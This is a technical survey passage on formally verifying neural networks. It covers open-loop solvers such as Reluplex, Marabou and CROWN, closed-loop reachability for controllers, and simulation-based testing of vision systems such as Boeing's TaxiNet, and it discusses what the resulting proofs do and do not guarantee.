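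The same thing happened on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where Katz and colleagues report that after Reluplex split on about 10% of the neurons, the tightened limits often determined the states of all the others. They gave several solvers four hours each for eight simple properties. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three. The realistic properties took longer. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which the property applied in just under eight hours. Property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow, took about four and a half days for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

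Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but by default it now uses little of the original algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement that adds up how far a candidate solution violates the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce the total to zero. Marabou can also produce a certificate that a separate program checks, so users don't have to trust the solver. In the example above, the certificate would add the two inequalities to show that x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would have to sum to at least 1.

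Marabou also has uses that don't involve vehicles. One group used it to check a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, testing whether users could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. They could not in the vast majority of the cases the group examined, but in some they could.

### Star sets

Another exact approach passes the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, represent this set as a star set, which contains all points

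c + Gα, where α satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

Here c is a fixed point, the columns of G are directions, and α lists how far to go in each direction. Multiplying by weights and adding constants changes only c and G, so the linear part of a layer takes little computation and is exact. At each neuron, the algorithm checks whether the input takes both positive and negative values within the set. If it doesn't, the neuron's state is known. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the star in two and continues with each part separately.

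In the example, α starts out as the pair (x₁, x₂). The first neuron's input can have either sign, so the algorithm cuts the square of inputs along the line x₁ = x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron's input is never positive, so h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. In the other half, y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Two neurons could have produced four cases, but only two occur. The method loses no information, because every neuron's value remains an expression in the same α. Its drawback is that the number of pieces can double at every neuron.

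NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can also avoid cutting a star in two by giving the neuron's output a new variable and bounding it with a few inequalities. This produces one slightly larger star instead of two exact ones. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested both versions on property 3 for all 45 networks. Reluplex took 28,454 seconds, the exact stars took 1,371, and ReluVal, a competing exact tool based on intervals and splitting, took 416. The approximate stars took 52 seconds but proved the property for only 29 of the 42 networks that satisfy it.

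Much of the later progress came from engineering. Bak and colleagues built a faster star-set tool, nnenum. It settled 120 of 180 ACAS Xu cases within ten minutes each when it followed one piece all the way through the network before starting the next, compared with about 90 when it advanced all the pieces together. With further improvements, it settled all 180 within that limit on a laptop. This work has closer ties to the military programs than Reluplex does. One member of the team worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Vanderbilt hosts the paper on its Assured Autonomy website.

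### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed, but it can keep much more information than plain intervals. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN, which encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

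ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the proof succeeds without splitting. CROWN tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs, information that the intervals lost. But it bounds the bent ReLU with a straight line, so at z = 0 the bound allows 0.5 even though the neuron outputs 0. This error doesn't prevent the proof here, but in a deep network such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

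For a larger network, CROWN works backward from the output. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if a larger value would increase the output and with its lower line otherwise. At the input layer, this gives a bound of the form y ≤ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b. If each input may differ by at most ε from a given value, the largest value of this expression is its value at the given point plus ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). Zhang and colleagues could do this for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

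The lower line can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. Suppose we want to show that y ≥ −0.5. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the bound is y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which guarantees only that y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, the inputs cancel again and the bound is y ≥ 0. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks.

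If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases and computes new bounds for each. The verifier drops a case once its bounds prove the property and splits the remaining cases further. But splitting one neuron tightens the bounds on other neurons only if the verifier uses the new condition when computing them.

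In the example, suppose the verifier needs an upper bound for h₂ in the case x₁ ≥ x₂. The true maximum is 0, but the straight line gives (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, which reaches 1 over the full square of inputs. β-CROWN adds a nonnegative multiple of x₁ − x₂ to this bound. The bound remains valid because x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this case, so the addition cannot lower the bound for any input being considered. Adding ½(x₁ − x₂) cancels the inputs and reduces the bound over the whole square from 1 to 0.5.

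The tool that combines these techniques, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool also adds inequalities that cut off impossible combinations of values, and gives some smaller networks to an exact integer programming solver. The once separate approaches have largely merged, as Marabou now computes CROWN-style bounds by default. Hardware also helped the combination, because bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Brix and colleagues report that by 2022 the top three teams in the competition all used these processors.

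### Local robustness

To write Property 3, someone had to know what an aircraft should do. For image classifiers, researchers wanted a property they could state without defining "cat" or "pedestrian", and they got one from adversarial examples. Katz and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and others, for the observation that a slight change to an input can make a network err. The altered image may look the same to a person. Local robustness rules out such errors for changes of up to δ in each coordinate of one given input.

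A local robustness specification requires only a photograph and a choice of δ, so a dataset of 10,000 photographs supplies 10,000 specifications. Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied property of neural networks, because it is generic. The field's two most familiar test problems, ACAS Xu and local robustness, both came from outside Assured Autonomy.

The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on δ. Katz and colleagues tested five points in one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 but proved robustness for δ = 0.025, so the network stops being robust there somewhere between those values. At another point, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. A larger neighborhood usually leaves more neurons whose state the verifier has to work out.

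Robustness is a weak substitute for correctness, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. A proof also covers only one photograph and the images that differ from it by at most a small δ per pixel, which excludes the same street in the rain. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. They could prove it only for small networks, because the second copy doubles the number of neurons and the search is no longer confined to a small region.

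### Present reach

The figures from 2017 to 2020 are out of date. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), the best verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for properties such as local robustness, but networks beyond a few million are still a challenge. α,β-CROWN accepts most common types of layer, including transformers, the architecture behind language models.

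The difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on the size of the input set as on the number of neurons. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), Tran, Bak and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but only for small sets of images derived from known attacks. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny by comparison, yet some of their properties took days to check because they cover a wide range of flight situations. A verifier that can handle a million-neuron network for images close to one photograph may still be unable to prove anything about all photographs of pedestrians.

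Some tools handle larger networks and input sets by weakening the guarantee. NNV, for example, now offers a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sample runs of the network to estimate limits on its outputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that this method's guarantees are only probabilistic. The method is therefore closer to the forecasts DARPA requested in AIQ than to a proof over every input.

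### What a proof leaves out

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round the results. Manino and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, the function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They report that such discrepancies in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

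Verifying the program code itself would solve this problem, but the tools for that are much less developed. When Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic, which can introduce errors into its results. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep these errors small but acknowledge that the checks do not guarantee soundness. Marabou's certificates can expose the solver's mistakes, but not rounding errors in the aircraft's computer.

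A proof also covers only the inputs in its input set. Property 3 does not apply to an aircraft 1,900 feet away, and a network with five inputs cannot represent a second intruder. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may respond correctly to the reported distance but not to the actual one. Retraining changes the weights, so the network then needs a new proof.

The specification can also be wrong, even when the network is fine. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory. A violation of property 8, however, exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining.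 The verifier returned the same kind of result in both cases, so people who knew the system had to judge whether the network was at fault.

A correct and proven property may not be the one that matters. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on these networks addresses open-loop properties, although the purpose of the system is to avoid collisions. At the speeds specified in Property 3, for example, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft about 22 feet to the side in that time. A network can therefore satisfy the property in every case it covers and still give its warning too late.

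## Proofs about a neural network steering a machine

DARPA wanted Assured Autonomy to make whole vehicles safe, but a proof about a network alone covers only part of a vehicle. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues on their Vanderbilt project for the program, lists the verification of components, subsystems and whole systems among the project's goals. Verifying a whole system requires analyzing the closed loop, in which each command changes the state that the network reads next.

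Tools for this problem appeared just as the program was starting. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool built at the University of Pennsylvania under an Assured Autonomy contract and describes it as the first to verify closed-loop properties of neural network controllers. That slightly overstates its novelty, since *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) cites work from 2015 that had tried this with the physics simplified into discrete steps. Dutta and colleagues developed their own tool, Sherlock, at the University of Colorado with money from AFRL and the National Science Foundation. The third early tool was Vanderbilt's NNV.

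### Why errors build up

Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller issues the command u = −x, and the physics is

x′ = x + 0.1u,

where x′ is the next state. Each step therefore multiplies x by 0.9. If x starts between 1 and 1.2, it lies between 0.9 and 1.08 after one step, and the range has shrunk by 10%.

Now suppose a verifier stores x and u as two separate intervals, with x between 1 and 1.2 and u between −1.2 and −1. Its bounds on the next state are 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. To reach 0.88, x would have to be 1 while the controller responded to an x of 1.2. That can't happen, but the two intervals don't record how u depends on x. As a result, the computed range gets 10% wider at every step.

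| Steps | True width | Computed width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 23.5 |

The computed range is still sound, since it contains every state the system can reach. But after 50 steps it runs from about −11.7 to 11.7, so the verifier can't prove that x stays below 10, although x is almost zero by then.

Errors also build up when the verifier uses simple shapes to represent sets of possible states. Suppose the physics rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier encloses the result in an upright square. Each new square is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, while the computed one is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect, and it was a problem in reachability analysis long before the method was applied to neural networks.

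Dutta and colleagues showed how bad this gets in practice, using a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. The system has four state variables and a controller of 300 neurons. They first combined two existing tools, one that computed the range of the network's commands and another, Flow*, that computed the motion. The computed set became useless after two control steps. When they instead kept the command as a function of the state, they could follow the cart for 20 steps and beyond. *POLAR* (2021) also distinguishes methods that bound only a network's output range from methods that approximate the function it computes.

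### Sherlock, Verisig and NNV

At each control step, Sherlock replaces the network with a polynomial that only has to be accurate for the states the machine can be in at that moment. It runs the network on samples from this set and fits the polynomial to the results. The fit alone proves nothing, because the network may behave differently between the samples. Sherlock therefore approximates the polynomial by linear pieces, with a known error, and asks an optimization solver for the largest and smallest difference between these pieces and the network. Adding the two errors gives a guarantee of the form

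u = p(x) + e, with e between −ε and ε.

Flow* then uses this formula to compute the motion. In the one-number example, let p(x) = −x and ε = 0.01. Substituting the formula into the physics gives x′ = 0.9x + 0.1e, so each step shrinks the width of the range by 10% and then adds 0.002. After 50 steps the computed width is about 0.021 instead of 23.5. This works only if the errors from earlier steps also stay in the formula, so Dutta and colleagues used a Flow* option that keeps them there. They note that a low-degree polynomial fits poorly over a large set of states, and that the errors can still grow very large when nearby paths move apart before they converge.

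Verisig leaves the network as it is but writes it in a different language. It handles networks whose neurons use smooth S-shaped functions, the sigmoid or the similar tanh. If a neuron's input is z, its sigmoid output is the value that g reaches at time t = 1 under

dg/dt = z·g(1 − g), starting from g = 0.5.

For z = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88, the sigmoid of 2. The time here is artificial, and the car doesn't move while it passes. The whole network becomes a hybrid system, meaning one that follows differential equations and occasionally switches from one set to another. Each layer has its own set. Engineers already had tools for hybrid systems, because a car that changes gear is one too. Verisig combines the network's equations with the machine's and passes the result to Flow*.

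Ivanov and colleagues tried this on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. Researchers usually count the task as solved if a controller averages a reward of at least 90 over 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues instead proved that their controller earns at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They could not prove it for the remaining range down to −0.6, and when they looked there, they found a start that earned only 88, a shortfall that an average over random starts can easily hide.

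NNV keeps the connection between state and command by using star sets, which describe both with the same variables α. In the one-number example, the state is x = 1.1 + 0.1α, with α between −1 and 1, the command is u = −1.1 − 0.1α, and the next state is 0.99 + 0.09α. This result is exact, so the width shrinks as it should. The method is exact only when the physics is linear. For nonlinear physics, NNV passes the set to CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, and the result is an over-approximation.

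### The cruise control problem

The developers of the three tools compared them in 2019 on a few shared problems, and one of these, adaptive cruise control, is still in use. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, describe two cars in one lane. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the car behind. Every 0.1 seconds it receives its own speed, the gap, the relative speed and two fixed settings, and it outputs an acceleration command c. Each car's speed v and acceleration a then follow

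dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v².

The acceleration thus approaches the command gradually, closing about 63% of the difference in half a second, and the last term stands for air drag. The car in front suddenly brakes with a command of −2 meters per second squared. For the next 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap must satisfy

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed.

The front car starts between 90 and 110 meters along the road and the car behind between 10 and 11, so the gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79 meters. The car behind is going at most 30.2 meters per second, so it needs a gap of at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 meters. It starts with at least 26.72 meters to spare.

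A network that ignored the car in front and held its speed at 30.2 meters per second would still pass. Without drag, the front car, which starts at 32 meters per second or slightly more, would cover at least 139.5 meters in the 5 seconds, and the car behind would cover 151. The gap would fall from 79 to 67.5 meters, still 15 more than the rule requires. The car behind would break the rule after about 6.7 seconds and hit the other car after about 10. To fail within 5 seconds, the network would have to accelerate at about 0.9 meters per second squared the whole time. The proof therefore rules out a network that speeds up at the wrong moment, but not one that never brakes.

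The large margin also explains why rough methods succeed. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, Sherlock needed only a linear function to approximate the network, with an error of up to 0.12 in the command. Even if that error were always in the same direction, it would use up roughly 2 of the 15 meters.

The proof also depends on a model that leaves out most of what makes driving hard:

- The road is straight and level, the tires always grip, and both cars respond to commands with exactly the same lag.
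- The network receives the true gap and speeds, without noise or delay.
- The driver in front brakes at a constant, gentle rate, and nobody cuts in.

Tran and colleagues made the problem harder and found that a small change in the modeled physics can reverse the result. In their version, the front car brakes with a command of −5, and the starting margin can be as small as 6.3 meters. With linear physics, NNV proved the controller safe when the front car started at 29 to 30 meters per second, but the controller was unsafe when that car started below 27. When they added the drag term, the controller became unsafe in every case they tried, although at 30 meters per second drag slows a car by less than 0.05 meters per second squared. They called this surprising and attributed it to the network having been trained on the linear model. The result also suggests that the original proof had succeeded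 only narrowly.

A longer horizon would make the cruise control problem more meaningful, but errors would have more time to grow. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids this problem by returning to the kind of argument used for the braking controller. The first step is to prove in differential dynamic logic that any controller whose commands meet a certain condition keeps the car safe forever. A verifier then checks, in open loop, that the network's commands meet the condition in every relevant state. For several cruise control networks, this check took between 47 and 300 seconds, and the first proof remains valid after retraining. However, somebody has to find the condition, which is easy for two cars in a lane and much harder for a vehicle with more complicated motion.

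Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the same logic in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* to prove that a car in a single highway lane avoids collisions on trips of any length, even if its braking force and reaction time vary. The proof also helped them find inconsistencies between the written description of the problem and the accompanying simulator. After trying to fix these, they still found many counterexamples, which they took as a sign of faults in the training environment.

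### A verified racing car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2019) applied Verisig to a small racing car, the F1/10, and then drove the real car. The car moves through hallways with right-angle turns at up to about 2.4 meters per second. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 1,081 laser rays. A neural network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

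The proof needed a model of the car's motion, with four state variables, and a model of the sensor. For the sensor model, Ivanov and colleagues calculated the length of each ray from the positions of the car and the surrounding walls. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimeters wide in the middle of the hallway. The researchers wanted to prove that it would stay at least 30 centimeters from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn.

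The full LiDAR scan was far more than Verisig could handle, so they used 21, 41 or 61 rays. They trained twelve networks for 21 rays, each with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons, and Verisig verified seven of them. To keep the errors small, they had to cut the strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimeters wide, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. With 41 rays, Verisig verified one of two networks on 98 of 100 pieces, and the remaining 2 pieces were still running after 24 hours. It verified neither of the networks with 61 rays.

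Analyzing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time, so a faster method for doing it would have helped very little. Most of the difficulty came from the rest of the model, especially the sensor. Near a corner, a sensor ray may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

The team then drove each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times in a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the same hallway as it was. Adding up their results for the networks that Verisig had and had not verified gives the following numbers of runs without a crash:

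| | Surfaces covered | Hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified networks | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 unverified networks | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior in the covered hallway, but the verified networks were safe in 91% of those runs and the others in 90%. The small difference isn't very surprising, because a proof attempt can fail even when a network is safe, for example if the verifier runs out of time.

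In the unchanged hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. The theorem assumed that every ray returns the true distance to a wall, so these crashes don't contradict it. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the sensor reports that nothing is there. The team removed five rays near the turn in simulation and saw similar crashes, but it could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

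The researchers learned more from how hard a network was to verify than from whether verification succeeded. The two verified networks that crashed so often had needed the narrower 0.2-centimeter pieces, a sign that small changes in their inputs greatly altered their behavior. The five that Verisig had verified with 0.5-centimeter pieces were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the unchanged hallway. But the training method may explain this equally well. All five came from the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and the sixth network from that algorithm, which Verisig failed to verify because the software crashed, did just as well in driving tests.

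### What newer tools do differently

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, follows Sherlock's basic plan but builds the stand-in for the network differently. Sherlock fits a polynomial and then solves an optimization problem to find the error. CROWN-Reach uses bound propagation, which computes linear upper and lower bounds on the command directly from the weights. These bounds are functions of the state, so they preserve the connection between state and command, and the tool combines them with Flow*'s description of the motion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that this works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. In 2019, Verisig could not handle ReLU networks, and Sherlock and NNV could handle little besides them.

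CROWN-Reach also applies branch and bound to the starting states. If the reachable set is too loose, it cuts the starting set into smaller pieces and analyzes them in parallel. Linear bounds are tighter on a small piece because the network is closer to linear there. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour, while CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds. CORA now uses sets with curved boundaries, which follow nonlinear motion more closely than sets with flat sides.

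Another tool, immrax, is very fast but assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which can change the result. For one pendulum controller, three tools proved the required property when the network issued a new command every 0.05 seconds. Under continuous control, immrax found that the same network violates the property. Both results are correct because they describe different systems.

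Other researchers put the network and the physics into a single optimization problem, which is more precise but takes much more computation. *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and encloses the nonlinear physics between linear pieces, much as CROWN encloses a neuron between two lines. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) adds a backward search, which starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could have led to them. If x ≥ 2 is unsafe in the one-number example, the state one step earlier must have been at least 2.22, and the state 50 steps earlier at least 388, so no starting state between 1 and 1.2 can be unsafe after 50 steps. Going backward through a real network is much harder, because many different inputs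 can produce the same command.

The tools have become faster and more general, but the problems they solve are still small. Both the 2019 and 2026 comparisons report that none of their controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, although verifiers can handle far larger networks in open loop. The largest machines in the 2026 comparison have 12 state variables. In 2019, Dutta and colleagues had already tried a quadrotor model with 17 variables, but from a starting set at most 0.01 wide in any direction. All of these models have fewer than the 20 dimensions Neema had sketched for the first phase of Assured Autonomy. The racing car has only four state variables, but Verisig still could not handle its sensor at 61 rays.

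## Camera-based systems tested in simulation

Verisig could not handle a LiDAR model with 61 rays. A camera produces far more numbers per reading, and their relationship to the scene is harder to describe mathematically than the distance to a wall. Boeing gave the Assured Autonomy teams a camera-based problem. Its experimental taxiing system uses a camera on the right wing to keep an aircraft on the runway centerline. A neural network called TaxiNet reads each 360-by-200-pixel color image and estimates the cross-track error (distance from the centerline) and the heading error (angle to the centerline). A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

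### Why there is no formula for a runway image

Suppose we want to prove that TaxiNet's estimate is between 2.5 and 3.5 meters whenever the aircraft is 3 meters from the centerline. The output condition ψ is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write the input condition φ. That formula has to specify every image a camera could take from that position, in any light and weather, with each image described in terms of its 216,000 pixel values alone.

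*CAMUS* (2019) uses pedestrians to explain why it is difficult to specify what an image shows. Every grid of pixel values is an image, but few of these images make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. A formula that could determine from the pixels whether and where there are pedestrians would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network. The same is true of "obstacle on the runway", and text poses a similar difficulty for language models.

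In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) therefore specified the whole system instead, as Seshia, a member of their team, had earlier advised. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. This requirement isn't defined in terms of pixels, and the aircraft's position is always available in a flight simulator.

### VerifAI and Scenic

VerifAI is a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, that searches for simulated scenes in which a system violates its specification. The user describes scenes by physical features, such as the time of day or the position of a car. VerifAI picks values for these features, and a simulator renders the images and runs the whole system. A monitor then scores the run. For Boeing's requirement, the score is

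ρ = 1.5 − the largest distance from the centerline, in meters.

A run that strays 1.2 meters scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 meters scores −2.5. VerifAI can choose scenes independently of earlier scores, or use the scores to move toward scenes closer to failure. It also records the failures in a table so engineers can look for common causes. In one of Dreossi and colleagues' examples, a car had to steer around a disabled vehicle behind some traffic cones. Tests with VerifAI showed that the car's network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

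Users can write the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which each program describes a random distribution of scenes. For the taxiing problem, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote a program with these rules:

- The time is anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm.
- Two times in three there is no rain, and any of six cloud types is equally likely. Otherwise the rain intensity is between 25% and 100%, with clouds to match.
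- The aircraft starts up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline, up to 2,000 meters down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course.

### What the search found in TaxiNet

An aircraft that starts 8 meters off the centerline violates the 1.5-meter requirement immediately, so Fremont and colleagues gave it 10 seconds to get there. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the new requirement is

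◇[0,10] □ (cross-track error ≤ 1.5).

This means that the error falls to 1.5 meters or less within the first 10 seconds and stays there for the rest of the run. Each run lasted 30 seconds in the X-Plane flight simulator. At first, Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they didn't know where the gaps in the training data were.

The researchers simulated more than 4,000 random runs. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely. Plotting the scores against each feature revealed several causes of these failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off about 1,450 meters down the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

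Its failures on clear afternoons were more puzzling, because the images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. They also reran failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always met the requirement, which showed that the network, not the steering controller, caused the failures.

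They then retrained the network on images from Scenic programs, keeping the training set the same size:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the features | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes at the start of the runway and near the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers tested the new networks on the same distribution of scenes that most of the training images came from. Fixing one fault also made others worse. Compared with the networks in the two rows above it, the network in the last row did better near the crossing but worse along the rest of the runway. When the researchers instead gave the network trained on random scenes further training with extra images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

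Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the program's teams also tested their tools on a real taxiing aircraft.

### Proofs about small changes to an image

Researchers who want a proof about a vision network can settle for proving local robustness. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with an Airbus prototype that sorts small grayscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty background. The network has about 8,000 neurons and correctly classifies 1,145 of 1,342 test images.

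Besides arbitrary noise, they looked at changes in brightness and contrast, which are closer to what happens outdoors. To model brightness, they added one input b to the network, so that every pixel becomes

xᵢ + b, with b between −β and β.

The verifier, Marabou, then has to search only one dimension instead of 1,024. Elboher and colleagues found the network much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This is partly true by definition, because noise of up to 0.1 per pixel includes the case where every pixel gets brighter by 0.1, so any network robust to the noise is also robust to that brightness change.

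These proofs are open-loop and, like all local robustness proofs, cover only images close to the given ones. They also leave out the 197 images that the network already gets wrong. Neither model fits a shadow well, because a shadow darkens one part of the picture a lot and leaves the rest unchanged.

### A generative model in place of the camera

Proving something about the whole loop requires a mathematical model of the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained one in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, using a generative adversarial network (GAN). (This is Sydney Katz of Stanford, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.) In a GAN, one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

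Their generator G takes the cross-track error p, the heading error θ and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂. The extra numbers, called latent variables, account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centerline is visible. The researchers connected G to the perception network N:

(p̂, θ̂) = N(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂)), steering angle = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

The combined network has four inputs, and the input condition is just a range for each. This perception network is much simpler than Boeing's because it takes grayscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

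Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles, and the researchers used these to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, and pointing less than 10 degrees off course, gets close to the center within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not rule out that an aircraft starting near the edge and pointing outward would leave the runway first.

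The theorem covers every image the generator can produce, so the guarantee depends on the generator. Its 10,000 training images came from the simulator and showed one 200-meter stretch of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. They rejected one version of the generator because it produced only views between the centerline dashes. The version they used sometimes produced flawed images when z₁ or z₂ was close to −1 or 1, so they limited both to between −0.8 and 0.8.

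To check the generator, they calculated how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can produce. Producing images that no camera would take makes the proof harder but doesn't invalidate it. Leaving out images that a camera would take is more serious, because the aircraft may then encounter something the proof doesn't cover. The check can reveal omissions only among the training images, so a similar proof for TaxiNet would have missed the afternoon shadow unless the training data had included shadows.

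Researchers also studied the taxiing problem outside DARPA's program. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded this work, and Ladner and colleagues list a competition benchmark derived from its network. Cai and colleagues analyzed the same system in 2024. They tracked how the steering depends on the position and analyzed two control steps at a time, which reduced the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240.

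They also tested a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. Analyzing one step at a time, they could not prove any starting state safe, not even for a barely moving car 60 meters away, because the analysis marks whole cells as reachable. At 0.3 meters per second, a car moves 1.5 centimeters in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but the next cell, which the analysis marks as reachable, is 60 centimeters long. After 99 steps, or about 5 seconds, the reachable set extends to the obstacle. Analyzing three steps at a time reduced the error but left 39% of the cells undecided.

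Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. With the braking power given in the paper, even full braking can't stop the car in about 32% of the state space, so most of the failing cells would fail with any controller and reveal little about the network.

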